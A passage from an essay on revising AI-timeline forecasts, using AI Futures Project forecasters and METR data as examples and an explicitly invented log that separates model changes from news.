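By Bayes' rule, a positive finding should raise her forecast to 80% and a negative one should lower it to 30%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to her current 60%, so she expects no change on average. She should also decide beforehand how her forecast would change, if at all, if the evaluator can't get access.

The AI Futures Project came close to this when one of its forecasters said that upcoming data on research speed-ups would test its model. The model already gave a probability for each level of speed-up, so the group could see immediately how surprising METR's estimate was. But the group had not said in advance how a surprising result would change its forecast dates, so it had to decide within days, using evidence that frightened its members.

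Changes to the model belong in a separate column from news. When she changes both at once, she can first run the new model on the old data, which shows the effect of the model, and then add the new data. An invented log might look like this:

| Revision | Old forecast | Change from the model | Change from news | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 40% | None | Up 10 points, strong test results | 50% |
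| June | 50% | Down 15 points, corrected an error | Up 5 points, faster research | 40% |
| September | 40% | None | None | 40% |

Without the separate columns, the June revision would look like a response to bad news about AI, even though the only news that quarter was about faster progress.

Some changes come from neither source. In a discussion of the April revision, *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then thought more carefully and decided he was close to Lifland on both Automated Coder and AGI. He remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection. A forecaster can estimate this noise by answering the same question again a week later without looking at her first answer. If the two answers typically differ by ten points, she has little reason to publish a five-point revision.

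She also needs to allow for mistakes she hasn't found. Lifland did this in August by setting his Automated Coder date later than the model's. He had made the same kind of correction in April 2025, and it helped, but in November the surprise was in the other direction. Unless she has a specific reason to think her model is too fast, unknown mistakes should widen her forecast at both ends. This would move her ceiling on progress to an earlier date and lengthen the slow tail.
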